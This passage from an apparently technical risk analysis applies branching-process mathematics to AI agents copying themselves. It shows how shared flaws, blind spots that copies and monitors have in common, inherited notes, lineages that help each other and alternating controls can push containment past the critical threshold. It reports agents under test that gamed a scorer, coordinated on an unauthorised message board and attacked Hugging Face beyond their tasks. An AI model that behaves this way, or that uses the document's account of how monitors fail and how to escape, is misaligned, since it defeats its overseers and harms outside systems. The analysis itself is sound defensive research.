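The variance is a poor guide when offspring numbers have a *power-law tail*. The probability that a copy starts more than x others then falls like x^(−κ), where κ is the tail index. If κ = 2, a copy is a quarter as likely to start more than 200 others as to start more than 100. Under a negative binomial, the probability eventually falls exponentially. *Finite-time scaling for epidemic processes with power-law superspreading events* (2021) points out that the variance of a power law can be infinite. This happens when κ is below two, and no value of k can describe an infinite variance.

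Asmussen and Foss (2017), in *Regular Variation in a Fixed-Point Problem for Single- and Multiclass Branching Processes*, work out the tail of the cascade size in this case. Their informal argument, the principle of a single large jump, is short. Let N be the number of copies that the introduction starts. A cascade can exceed a large size x in two ways:

- The introduction itself is extremely prolific. Each of its offspring leads to a smaller cascade of 1/(1 − R) copies on average, so N has to exceed about (1 − R)x.
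- The introduction has an ordinary number of offspring, and the cascade descending from one of them exceeds x by itself. There are R offspring on average, so the probability is about R × P(T > x).

Adding the two gives P(T > x) ≈ P(N > (1 − R)x) + R × P(T > x), and therefore

P(T > x) ≈ P(N > (1 − R)x) / (1 − R).

A cascade contains 1/(1 − R) copies on average, and any one of them might be the prolific one. For a power-law tail with κ above one, *Precise large deviation for stationary sequence of branching process with immigration* (Guo and Hong, 2024) gives the equivalent form P(T > x) ≈ P(N > x)/(1 − R)^(κ+1). The cascade size T follows the same power law as the offspring number N, with a larger constant in front and no cut-off.

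Suppose that R is 0.8, κ is 2, and one copy in 100,000 starts more than 100 others. The chance that a cascade exceeds 500 copies through a single prolific copy is then about 5 × 1/100,000, or 0.005%. A negative binomial with k = 0.1 already gives 0.07%, so adding the power-law tail to it would change little at 500 copies. At 5,000 copies the power law gives the larger chance, about one in two million, compared with about one in 1.3 billion for the negative binomial.

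Large cascades also have a different shape. Kortchemski (2012), in *Limit theorems for conditioned non-generic Galton-Watson trees*, shows that when a subcritical cascade with power-law offspring reaches a large size n, one copy has almost always started about (1 − R)n others directly, and no other copy has started nearly as many. Kortchemski and Vetter (2025), in *Condensation in subcritical Cauchy Bienaymé trees*, extend the result to κ = 1, the heaviest tail for which the average can still be finite.

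At R = 0.8, a power-law cascade of 1,000 copies should therefore contain one copy that started about 200 of the others. Under even spread, the most prolific copy in a cascade that size typically starts five or six, and with negative binomial offspring and k = 0.1 it starts just under 40. A cascade grows this large only if its copies start more others in total than expected. Under the power law, one copy accounts for nearly all of that excess, while in the other two cases it is spread across many copies.

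The prolific copy usually appears early. Kortchemski shows that in a large cascade it belongs to generation i with probability (1 − R)R^i. At R = 0.8, it is the copy first introduced in one large cascade out of five, and it appears within the first five generations in two out of three. The cascade is also shallow, because its depth grows with the logarithm of its size n, as ln n / ln(1/R). At the same R, that is about 31 generations for 1,000 copies and 41 for 10,000, whereas an even cascade of 1,000 copies runs for roughly 80 generations. A defender who watches for cascades that last unusually long would have much less warning, because most of the growth follows from what one copy did.

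Lowering R also helps much less when the tail is a power law. Suppose new controls block ordinary copying and bring R from 0.8 to 0.5, but leave the tail of the offspring distribution unchanged. With κ = 2, the chance of a cascade of any given large size falls by a factor of about 16. With negative binomial offspring and k held at 0.1, the same drop in R makes a cascade of 500 copies about a million times less likely. To reduce the risk that much when the tail is a power law, the controls have to reach the few copies that could start hundreds of others.

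### Whether such tails occur

The best-known evidence for power-law spreading comes from coronaviruses, and researchers dispute it. Wong and Collins (2020), in *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, analysed data consisting mainly of 60 events in which one person infected more than six others, 15 from the first SARS virus and 45 from SARS-CoV-2. They found the numbers of secondary cases consistent with a *fat tail*, which falls more slowly than an exponential, and concluded that interventions should target the largest events. *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions* questions combining data from the two viruses, since the two largest events both came from the first SARS virus.

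*The role of super-spreaders in modeling of SARS-CoV-2* (2022) reports that a separate systematic investigation did not find a fat tail in the strict sense but confirmed that a minority of people caused most infections. The 2022 paper also shows why the question is hard to settle. When 5% of cases cause 80% of transmission, a fat-tailed distribution gives a higher probability than a negative binomial only beyond about 100 secondary cases, where there are very few observations.

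Disease data can't settle this for software, because the limits on spread are different. The size of a room and the length of an illness limit how many people one person can infect. An AI copy with valid credentials and an automated way to rent servers would face other limits, such as its budget, the provider's rate limits and the time until someone removes it. Any of these would eventually cut off a power law in the number of copies that one copy starts. If no copy can start more than 100 others, then at R = 0.8 a copy that reaches this limit leads to about 500 copies on average, and a cascade of several thousand needs several such copies. But if the limit is 10,000, the power law would hold across all the sizes considered here.

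A log that shows no copy starting many others does not rule out such copies. If one copy in 100,000 starts more than 100 others, a log of 10,000 copies has about a 90% chance of including none of them.

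## When copies succeed or fail together

Every model so far allows copies to differ in their average number of offspring but assumes that each copy's actual number is independent of the others'. This assumption is hard to defend for AI agents, because copies of one model run on the same weights, often on similar machines and under the same monitoring. A *shared shock* is a condition that raises or lowers the offspring numbers of many copies at once. Shared shocks can make a large cascade thousands of times more likely without changing R.

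### Where the dependence comes from

Two copies of a model that meet the same obstacle tend to try the same things. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared agents' errors on a set of forecasting questions. The errors had a correlation of 0.68 between agents running the same model and 0.40 between agents running different models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the agents always err together.

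A group of N agents whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to about N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the equivalent number levels off at 1/ρ, or about 1.5. When ten honest agents traded in a simulated market, they were all right or all wrong far more often than independent errors would allow, and the group did no better than a single agent.

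Mixing models weakens the dependence, though perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between accurate models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested models in simulated financial markets and found that sharing a provider had no effect. Two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. The two papers differ on providers, but both link capability to higher correlation. Capability is the more worrying factor if capable models are also the most able to copy themselves. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also warns that counting providers may overstate a system's diversity.

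Forecasting errors are only indirect evidence about copying, since a copy's success also depends on its host. But hosts share flaws too. One vulnerable program may run on thousands of machines, and a copy that gets into one of them can probably get into the rest. Different programs can also fail alike. In an experiment described in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, running 23 models between them, write 48 versions of one program in three languages. Many of the versions failed in the same places. Knight and Leveson had found the same with human programmers, who also make similar mistakes in the hard parts of a task.

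Copies under the same monitor also tend to escape it together, because a monitor that does not recognise what one copy is doing will probably miss others doing the same. Using another AI model as the monitor may not fix this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities improve, so an AI overseer may share the blind spots of the agents it watches. Teams of agents built on one model are also worse at catching each other's errors (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

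Communication between copies also makes their outcomes dependent, because one copy's discovery can increase the number of offspring that all the others produce. Some shared conditions help the defender. For example, if every copy calls the same hosted model with the same credential, revoking that credential stops them all at once.

### One draw for the whole cascade

The simplest shared shock is fixed at the start of a cascade. Suppose that 95% of introductions happen under normal conditions, where R is 0.2. In the other 5%, something has gone wrong for the defenders, and R is 2 for the whole cascade. The monitor might be down, or the introduced copy might hold an administrator's credentials that every descendant inherits. Given R, the number of offspring per copy still follows a Poisson distribution.

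The average R over introductions is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.29, well below one. If copies were independent, the average cascade would have 1.4 copies. But in the 5% of introductions where R = 2, a cascade has an 80% chance of taking off, so about 4% of all introductions lead to a take-off. Seventeen introductions give an even chance of at least one take-off.

If each copy instead draws its own R, 0.2 with probability 95% and 2 with probability 5%, the number of copies started by a single introduction has exactly the same distribution as before: 78.5% of introductions start no copies, 16.9% start one, 2.9% start two and 1.7% start three or more. Yet no cascade takes off, and the chance of 100 or more copies is around one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) by the Otter–Dwass formula. A copy with an R of 2 still appears now and then, but nearly all the copies it starts have an R of 0.2.

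The expected number of copies in each generation shows where the two cases part.

| Generation | One draw for the cascade | A separate draw for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 51 | 4 in a million |

With separate draws, the expected number of copies in generation n is 0.29ⁿ. With one draw, it is the average of Rⁿ, which is soon dominated by the rare value of 2. This expected number falls between the first and second generations before it starts to grow, so the process would seem to be dying out to an operator who stopped counting at the second generation.

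Data on a single generation therefore cannot distinguish separate draws from a shared one. Even with a million introductions, a histogram of how many copies each one started would look the same in both cases. Fitting a negative binomial to it would give a k of about 0.55, which suggests moderately uneven spread and a negligible chance of 100 copies. That is correct for separate draws, but a shared draw makes 100 copies much more likely than the fit suggests.

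To tell shared draws from separate ones, the analyst has to follow families for at least two generations. Under a shared draw, when an introduction starts three or more copies, its cascade has a 94% chance of being one of the bad ones, and each of those copies starts 1.9 more on average. Under separate draws, each copy starts an average of 0.29, however many its parent started. But only 1.7% of introductions start three or more copies, so the analyst would need hundreds of introductions to see more than a handful of such families.

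A shared shock matters even when R never exceeds one. In the earlier worked example, where R was 0.8, the probability of a cascade reaching 500 copies was 1.6 in 100 million. If R is 0.7 in half of all introductions and 0.9 in the other half, the average is still 0.8, but the probability rises to about one in 5,800. Almost all of that probability comes from the introductions where R is 0.9. When R is uncertain but fixed within a cascade, the probability of a large cascade depends mainly on the highest plausible R and how likely it is, both of which are hard to infer from the average.

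The same shock may also affect several cascades. Suppose 100 introductions happen under a new software release that may create bad conditions. If each introduction had its own 5% chance of bad conditions, the chance of at least one take-off would be 98%. If the release determines the conditions for all 100, the chance of any take-off is only 5%, but then about 80 take off together. The expected number of take-offs is four in both cases. A defender with enough staff to handle four at once would cope in the first case, but would probably fail in the second if the release created bad conditions.

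### A new draw in every generation

Conditions can also change during a cascade, as defenders patch a flaw or a new one appears. Mathematicians model this as a *branching process in a random environment*. An offspring distribution is drawn at random for each generation and applies to every copy in it. Given that distribution, the copies reproduce independently. According to *Galton-Watson processes in dynamical environments* (2024), Smith and Wilkinson introduced the model in the late 1960s and studied when the population dies out, and Athreya and Karlin generalised it in 1971.

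Let R₁, R₂, R₃, … be the reproduction numbers of successive generations, each drawn independently from the same distribution. For a given series of draws, the expected number of copies in generation n is the product R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ. A generation with R = 0.5 therefore cancels one with R = 2, even though their average is 1.25. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over many generations the average of log R determines whether that sum drifts up or down. Buraczewski and Dyszewski (2017) explain in *Precise large deviation estimates for branching process in random environment* that the population is certain to die out if the average of log R is zero or less. Otherwise, under mild conditions, it has some chance of surviving forever.

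The critical threshold thus applies to the geometric mean of R, which is never larger than the ordinary average, so a cascade can be certain to end even if its average R is above one. Cadotte gives a similar example in which a control suppresses reproduction in 40% of generations. At the edge of the safe range, the population multiplies by 1.4 in ordinary generations and by 0.56 in suppressed ones. The average multiplier is 1.064, but the geometric mean is 0.97. Cadotte proves that the chance of the population exceeding an upper limit b is at most (u/b)^α, where u is the starting population and α is an exponent found from the multipliers. This guarantee is weak here because α is about 0.3, so a population that starts at a hundredth of the limit could have up to a 25% chance of crossing it.

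The same kind of exponent governs the tail of the cascade size. When the average of log R is negative but some generations have R above one, there is usually a positive number κ that solves

E[R^κ] = 1,

where E means the average over the possible environments. For large sizes x, the probability that a cascade exceeds x then falls as x^(−κ). Buraczewski and Dyszewski attribute this result to arguments by Afanasyev and by Kesten, Kozlov and Spitzer. The tail is a power law and has no cut-off size.

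Suppose R is 0.5 in 80% of generations and 2 in the other 20%. The average is 0.8, as in the earlier examples. Since 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 2² = 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, κ is 2.

The exponent κ = 2 can also be derived by treating good and bad generations as a gambler's wins and losses. Each good generation doubles the expected number of copies and each bad one halves it, so reaching 2^j times the starting number takes j more good generations than bad ones. A gambler who wins each round with probability 0.2 and loses with probability 0.8 has a (0.2/0.8)^j chance, or one in 4^j, of ever being j rounds ahead. Doubling the size therefore divides the probability of reaching it by four, which matches a power law with exponent 2.

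With Poisson offspring, the probability of exceeding a large size x is roughly 54/x². A cascade reaches 500 copies with a probability of about 0.02%, and 5,000 copies with a probability of about one in 460,000. At a constant R of 0.8, the first would be more than 10,000 times rarer and the second too rare to matter. (The exact theorems exclude cases like this one, in which every possible value of log R is a multiple of the same number. The exponent is unaffected, but the constant 54 may vary slightly with x.)

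This power law comes from a long run of favourable generations, whereas the one in the previous section came from a single copy starting hundreds of others. Here no generation has an average above two, and the most prolific copy in a large cascade may have started only seven or eight others. In a cascade that becomes very large, favourable generations make up about 80% of the growth phase instead of the usual 20%, and the number of copies rises by around half in each generation. To an operator watching it, the cascade would look like an ordinary supercritical one.

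Afanasyev (2013), in *High level subcritical branching processes in a random environment*, worked out how long a process takes to reach a high level and how long it then lasts. In this example, a cascade that reaches 1,000 copies running at once takes about 17 generations to get there and about another 17 to die out. Both times grow only with the logarithm of the level, so reaching 10,000 copies takes about 22 generations.

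The tail's heaviness depends on how strong the good generations are. Throughout the next table, the average R is 0.8 and 20% of generations are good.

| R in ordinary generations | R in good generations | κ | Effect of doubling the size on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | divides it by 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | divides it by 8 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | divides it by about 400 |
| 0.75 | 1 | none | no power law |

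In the last row, R never exceeds one, so no sequence of environments can make the expected number of copies grow. In the third row, cascade sizes follow a power law in principle, but it falls so steeply that very large cascades remain rare. Mild fluctuations in R are therefore a minor concern compared with occasional generations in which R goes well above one.

The tail becomes extremely heavy near the threshold. If the average of log R is exactly zero, every cascade still ends, but Afanasyev (1999) proved in *On the maximum of a critical branching process in a random environment* that, for one family of offspring distributions, the probability of exceeding x falls only as 1/ln x. A cascade is then half as likely to exceed a million copies as to exceed 1,000. For independent copies at R = 1, it is about 1/32 as likely.

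All the cascades running at a given moment face the same conditions, so repeated introductions do not average these fluctuations away. *Limit Theorems for Branching Processes with Immigration in a Random Environment* (2020) finds that in a subcritical process with a steady supply of newcomers, the number present at any one time also has a power-law tail. An operator might see a few dozen stray copies for months and then several thousand, with no change in the rate of introductions.

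### How long a shock lasts

How long a shock lasts can matter as much as how often it occurs. A shock could last for the whole cascade or for a single generation, but most real ones fall somewhere in between. A flaw stays open until somebody patches it, and a monitoring outage may span several generations or less than one.

Cadotte shows this with a small example in which a population starts at 1 and a safety limit stands at 3. Without shocks it would change by at most 10% in a generation. In each generation, a shock either doubles or halves the result, and both are equally likely. Crossing the limit within two generations takes two doublings in a row. If the first shock persists, so that a doubling is always followed by another, the population crosses with probability 1/2. If the shocks alternate, it never does. An observer who recorded only how often each shock occurred would find the same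 50:50 split in every generation of both processes. (Independent shocks would give 1/4.)

Cadotte's populations follow fixed rules apart from the shocks, with no chance variation between individual copies. The next table makes a similar comparison for cascades. It keeps the earlier values of R (0.5 in 80% of cases and 2 in 20%) and changes only how widely the copies share each draw. A single introduction has the same offspring distribution in every row.

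| Who shares a draw | Chance of 100 or more copies | Chance of 500 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (each copy draws its own) | 0.3% | about one in 1.3 million |
| All copies in a generation | about 0.4% | about 0.02% |
| All copies in the cascade | 16% | 16% |

If copies in the same generation share a draw, the chance of reaching 100 copies barely changes, but reaching 500 becomes more than 200 times as likely. If the whole cascade shares one draw, both outcomes become common, because one introduction in five then starts a cascade with average spread above one. An operator who knows that bad conditions occur 20% of the time therefore also needs to know whether they come in isolated hours or all in one month.

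The comparison is also a reason to repair faults quickly. If defenders close every new hole within one generation of copies, the process does no worse than the middle row. A repair that takes a day is fast enough if a generation lasts a week, but if a generation lasts ten minutes, the repair spans 144 generations and the flaw is effectively permanent.

### Competition between copies

Dependence can also slow a cascade. When copies compete for the same machines, credentials or computing time, each success leaves less for the rest. This has little effect on small cascades if the copies choose at random among a great many machines. But copies of one model may not choose at random, because the shared tendencies that make them succeed together can also lead them to the same machines.

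Suppose that all the copies prefer the same 200 machines and that each machine can host a copy only once. If 100 attempts fall at random on those machines, about 21 hit a machine that an earlier attempt has already reached. This share rises as the cascade grows. At R = 2, once half of the machines have been used, each copy starts only one other on average, and the number of new copies stops rising. A cascade that takes off reaches about 80% of the machines, or 160 copies, before it dies out. In the 0.2-or-2 example, the 4% chance of unlimited growth would become a 4% chance of a cascade of about 160 copies.

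An operator should be cautious about relying on this limit, because it disappears if the copies widen their search when their preferred machines run out, which a capable agent might well do. Copies that can communicate might also divide the targets between them and waste fewer attempts. According to Cadotte, when copies differ in inherited traits, competition for computing capacity and credentials can also influence which kinds of copy leave descendants.

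### Agents that joined in at Hugging Face

The dependence in these models is an assumption. The best-documented case of many agents acting together is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. The account below is from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), except where another source is named.

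OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cyber-security test and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. In doing so, some found they could leave messages for one another. More than 50 agents were using the resulting message board within a few hours. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI confirmed in its report that it had not enabled communication between agents.

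OpenAI had started all the agents involved. Their number grew as agents that were already running found the board and joined in, and as OpenAI launched further batches. The incident therefore gives no estimate of R or k for copying, but the agents' decisions were plainly not independent. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. According to METR, they thought the board's research would be widely useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

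The 90% figure describes only agents that had already chosen to use an unauthorised channel. These were a small minority of the agents launched, so the figure cannot show how a typical agent would have responded to an invitation. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable", and their data did not include a small part of the activity.

Several of the mechanisms described above appear in the record. The agents shared a trigger, since many of them had impossible tasks and the same reason to cheat. They also shared discoveries. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and a second confirmed it, hundreds of others abandoned their work and turned to the attack. A few agents had disproportionate influence. One coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and of 30 agents that investigators sampled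 at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. It appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little working time left to join experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test.

The agents sometimes hindered each other. The coordinator reported duplicated effort, and the agents invented conventions for claiming a task or telling others to stop, but these did not always prevent conflicts. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at almost the same moment, including every central coordinator of the attack that the investigators had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The investigators do not know why so many agents stopped together.

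The incident suggests that the random-environment model is too optimistic in treating shocks as outside events whose frequency does not depend on how many copies are running. On the message board, the change came from inside the group. Hundreds of agents were searching, and one success redirected them all. If copies shared discoveries in the same way, the members of a larger cascade would be more likely to find something that raised R for all of them, which would make the cascade more likely to keep growing.

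## When copies inherit changes or help one another

Most of the models so far assume that how well a copy spreads is unrelated to how well the copies it starts will spread, which is doubtful for AI copies. A new copy usually receives something from its parent, such as instructions, notes or credentials, so a copy that spreads unusually well may start others that do too. A cascade that begins below the critical threshold can then cross it even if its environment doesn't change.

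### A matrix in place of R

A *multi-type branching process* models inherited differences between copies. Each copy has a type, which determines the average number of copies of each type that it starts.

Suppose that 10% of copies are prolific and start 4.4 others on average, while the rest start 0.4. If each new copy has a 10% chance of being prolific, whatever its parent's type, copies start 0.8 others on average and every cascade ends. Now suppose that prolific copies partly pass on their advantage, so that 30% of the copies they start are also prolific.

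| Started by | Prolific copies | Ordinary copies |
|---|---|---|
| A prolific copy | 1.32 | 3.08 |
| An ordinary copy | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The rows still add up to 4.4 for prolific copies and 0.4 for ordinary ones, so neither type starts more copies than before. But each prolific copy now starts 1.32 prolific copies on average. Because that is more than one, the prolific line can grow without help from the ordinary copies.

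The four numbers form a matrix, which takes the place of R. Over several generations the expected mix of types settles down, and from then on the expected total is multiplied by the same factor each time. That factor is the matrix's largest *eigenvalue*. For a matrix with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, it is

λ = ½ [a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc)].

λ is 1.43, and about 26% of copies are prolific once the mix of types settles, up from 10%. Without inheritance, the prolific row would be 0.44 and 3.96, and λ would be 0.80, the ordinary average. The critical threshold is λ = 1, provided that copies of the same type are independent and that each type can eventually produce descendants of every other type. An operator who measured offspring numbers without recording which copy started which could not tell which matrix applied.

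### A variant above the threshold

*The Role of Evolution in the Emergence of Infectious Diseases* (Antia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2003) uses a multi-type process to model pathogens that repeatedly enter a population from an outside reservoir. As Cadotte summarises the model, each transmission chain starts out in decline, but a single inherited change can produce a variant whose reproduction number exceeds one.

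A simple version for AI copies has two types. The original has R below one. Each copy it starts has a small probability μ of being a variant with a reproduction number of 2, and variants start only variants. The original then starts R(1 − μ) copies of its own type on average, so a cascade contains 1/(1 − R(1 − μ)) original copies. Each of those starts μR variants, and the expected number of variants arising directly from originals is

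μR / (1 − R(1 − μ)).

The eigenvalue is little use here. It equals 2 for any μ above zero, however small, so it shows that take-off is possible without showing how likely it is. That takes the extinction probabilities. With Poisson offspring, a variant at R = 2 takes off with probability 80%. If p is the probability that an introduction of the original type leads to take-off, then

p = 1 − e^(−R[(1 − μ)p + 0.80μ]).

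The next table solves this for μ = 1%.

| R of the original | Variants per introduction | Chance of take-off | Chance of at least one take-off in 100 introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.083 | 5.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.038 | 2.9% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.8% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 18% |

All four rows would count as contained if copies inherited no changes. The risk rises with R because a cascade that starts with R closer to one makes more copies before it ends, and each copy is another chance for a variant to appear. In Antia's model, too, raising transmission can make emergence more likely even while R stays below one. The large cascades in the earlier sections are therefore also dangerous because a cascade that reaches 100 copies has at least a 63% chance of including a variant.

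R matters even more if the change takes two steps. Suppose the first step gives no advantage, and only a copy that has taken the first can take the second, again with probability 1%. The chance of take-off is then 0.11% at R = 0.8 and 0.008% at R = 0.5. Cutting R from 0.8 to 0.5 reduces the risk about 14-fold, compared with less than fourfold when one step is enough.

Uneven spread helps the defender here. If k is 0.1 for both types, the expected number of variants is unchanged, but a variant at R = 2 takes off only 11% of the time. At R = 0.8, the chance that an introduction leads to a takeoff falls from 2.9% to about 0.4%.

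These percentages depend on μ and on the variant's R, and nobody has measured either for AI copies. The risk is roughly proportional to μ, so if μ is off by a factor of ten, the estimated risk is off by nearly as much. Variants in the model appear only by chance, with the same probability in every copy. This fits a virus better than an agent that can examine why its last attempt failed.

### What AI copies could pass on

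A copy can inherit changes to its parent's instructions, notes, tools or model weights. None of these changes requires repeating the model's original training. An agent can edit a text file or save a script in seconds. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights with further training, takes more computing power, but still far less than training a model from scratch.

The best evidence concerns notes that copies leave for their successors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes contained tests at the AI developer Anthropic. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that instances of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, did better after reading such notes, and that their success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

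If gains like these carried over to real copying, they would break the assumption that variants are rare. Suppose each copy makes 1.5 attempts on average, each attempt succeeds at the rate seen in the test, and that rate rises in equal steps over five generations and then levels off. R would be 0.68 for the introduced copy and 1.26 from generation five onwards. With Poisson offspring, about one introduction in nine would start a cascade that keeps growing, even though testing only the introduced copy would give an R well below one.

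That calculation goes well beyond the evidence. Zhou and Freeman call their evaluations simplified, and a better test score does not necessarily mean more surviving copies. Notes that help on one kind of machine may be useless or misleading on another. Cadotte accepts that the tests show copies inheriting and revising their parents' working state, but points out that Darwinian evolution also requires inherited differences to affect how many descendants each lineage leaves.

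The evidence on tools comes from a shared library, through which changes pass between agents less directly than from parent to copy. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that in three of six models, harmful code that agents had copied into their own new tools persisted after the originals were removed. Deleting the first bad version may therefore leave its descendants in place.

Fine-tuning would make a change harder to remove. The *persona self replication experiment*, published on LessWrong, looks at whether a model's weights come to support a persona that was first set by written instructions. If a trait moved into the weights, deleting the instructions would no longer remove it, and every copy of those weights would have it. The small file-based agents described at the start are more likely to pass on changes through instructions and notes, because they usually borrow a model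 they can't retrain.

### Lineages that help each other

Two lineages that would each die out alone can also cross the threshold together. Cadotte suggests a case in which one lineage obtains credentials that the second needs, and the second supplies the first with computing capacity or storage.

A two-by-two matrix seems to capture how two lineages spread when each can also start copies of the other. If each copy of lineage A starts an average of 0.8 copies of A and 0.4 of B, and each copy of B starts 0.8 of B and 0.4 of A, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Starting from one copy of A, the expected number of copies is 1.2 in the first generation and 1.44 in the second. Someone who counted only the copies each lineage starts of itself would find an average of 0.8 for both and expect the cascade to end.

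But Cadotte warns that this matrix does not describe mutual help. The 0.4 means that a copy of A starts copies of B whether or not any B already exists. A single A would therefore soon be joined by copies of B, so R = 0.8 would never describe its spread. In true mutual help, each lineage starts only its own kind, but does so more successfully when the other is present.

Suppose, then, that the reproduction number of A depends on b, the number of copies of B running at the time:

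R = 0.8 + 0.8 × b/(30 + b),

and that B depends on A in the same way. Alone, each has R = 0.8. With 30 partners, each has R = 1.2. The threshold falls at ten partners, where R is exactly 1. If chance variation is ignored, 30 copies of each become 36, then 45, then 57. Five of each dwindle away.

Containment of such a pair can no longer be judged from a single number, because the same two lineages shrink when they are rare and grow when they are common. If one copy of each is introduced, both lineages will usually die out, since one partner raises R only to 0.83. They may grow without limit if many copies are introduced at once, or if both lineages happen to produce large cascades at the same time. A moderately large cascade, which earlier sections treated as an outcome to avoid, can therefore also lead to unlimited growth.

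Cadotte tested a similar rule in a simulation with births left to chance. Each lineage started with 256 agents and ran for 12 generations in each of 32 runs. Alone, both lineages shrank to about 3% of their starting numbers on average. Together, with the bonus for meeting a partner, both grew in all 32 runs, to nearly 20 times their starting numbers. They shrank together when the bonus was switched off, which shows that the growth came from the interaction and not from having twice as many agents.

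The total number of agents can also be a poor guide to later growth. In a version without chance, where one unit stands for a fixed number of agents, Cadotte started one pair of lineages at 1 and 0.25 units, and another at 2 and 0.1 units. The first pair shrank slightly for seven generations and then grew to about 350,000 units by generation 60. The second pair started with more agents in total but nearly vanished, because its larger lineage had too few partners.

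These results come from theory and simulation by a single author, who chose the size of the benefit in advance. They show that testing two lineages separately can miss growth that occurs when they are together. How often real agents would help each other this much still needs to be measured, though the agents at Hugging Face did pass discoveries to one another.

### Rules that fail when they alternate

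Defenders usually change their controls during a cascade, patching one route, then another, and moving workloads between systems. The previous section showed that switching between controls that each hold R below one cannot produce growth when there is only one type of copy. With two types, such switching can produce growth.

Cadotte shows why with a pair of rules involving two abstract types, which could represent copies on laptops and copies on servers.

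- Under rule A, each laptop copy starts two server copies, and server copies start none.
- Under rule B, each server copy starts two laptop copies, and laptop copies start none.

Under rule A alone, one laptop copy starts two server copies, and the cascade stops there. Rule B alone ends every cascade just as quickly. If the rules alternate, starting with A, the laptop copy starts two server copies just before rule B lets server copies spread. Those two start four laptop copies just before rule A returns. The number of copies doubles in every generation and passes a trillion by the fortieth.

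The example looks contrived because each rule shuts off one type completely and the switches match the generations exactly. Cadotte therefore repeats it with every zero in the two matrices replaced by 0.1, so that each type always starts a few copies of both. Each rule's largest eigenvalue is then 0.55, well below one, but alternating the rules still doubles the population in each generation. Strict alternation is the worst case, but 58 of the 256 possible eight-generation schedules produce growth if repeated.

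A stricter defence can do worse than a laxer one. Suppose that under each of two older rules, each type starts 0.9 copies of its own kind and none of the other. The population then shrinks by 10% per generation, whatever order the rules are applied in. Replacing them with the pair above lowers the eigenvalue under each rule from 0.9 to 0.55, but raises the growth factor under alternation from 0.9 to 2.0 per generation.

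One way to rule this out is to keep each rule in force for longer. In the version with 0.1s, Cadotte proves that if every rule lasts at least two generations, the population may grow briefly after a switch but always dwindles in the long run.

The other is to look for a set of positive weights, one for each type of copy, such that every rule lowers the expected total weight of all running copies, whichever type the population starts from. If such weights exist, no order of rules can produce growth. The original pair fails this test. Rule A turns one laptop copy into two server copies, so a laptop copy must weigh more than two server copies. Rule B requires a server copy to weigh more than two laptop copies, and no positive weights satisfy both conditions.

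Real copies would reproduce at different times, so some would always be in the wrong place when the rules changed. That should weaken the effect, but the 58 schedules suggest that growth does not depend on perfect timing.

### Selection among copies that never change

If copies already differ in R and pass their differences on, the average R can rise without any new variant, help between copies or change in the rules. Suppose 100 copies escape together. Ninety have R = 0.6, ten have R = 1.1, and each new copy has the same R as its parent.

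| Generation | Slower copies | Faster copies | Total | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 19 | 13 | 33 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 22 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 26 | 26 | 1.09 |

The table gives expected numbers. The average R climbs from 0.65 to above one, even though no copy has a higher R than its parent, because copies with a higher R make up a growing share of the population. In each generation, the average rises by the variance of R among the copies divided by their average R. This is a special case of the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology that Cadotte uses in a more general form.

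If the number of offspring per copy follows a Poisson distribution, there is an 86% chance that at least one of the ten faster copies starts a line that keeps growing. A defender watching this population would still see it fall by more than three-quarters over six generations, and might well conclude that the controls were working. The warning sign is that a few family lines persist while most disappear.

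Selection can also push a population past a limit on some other behaviour. In Cadotte's example, a permitted population starts with nine agents that each have a 1% chance of an unauthorised spawn and one agent with a 51% chance. The average is 6%, below the limit of 11%. If the riskier agent and its descendants reproduce twice as fast as the others, the average reaches 16% two generations later. Even an audit that checked every agent at the start, and correctly found that none would change, would give false assurance that the average would stay below the limit.

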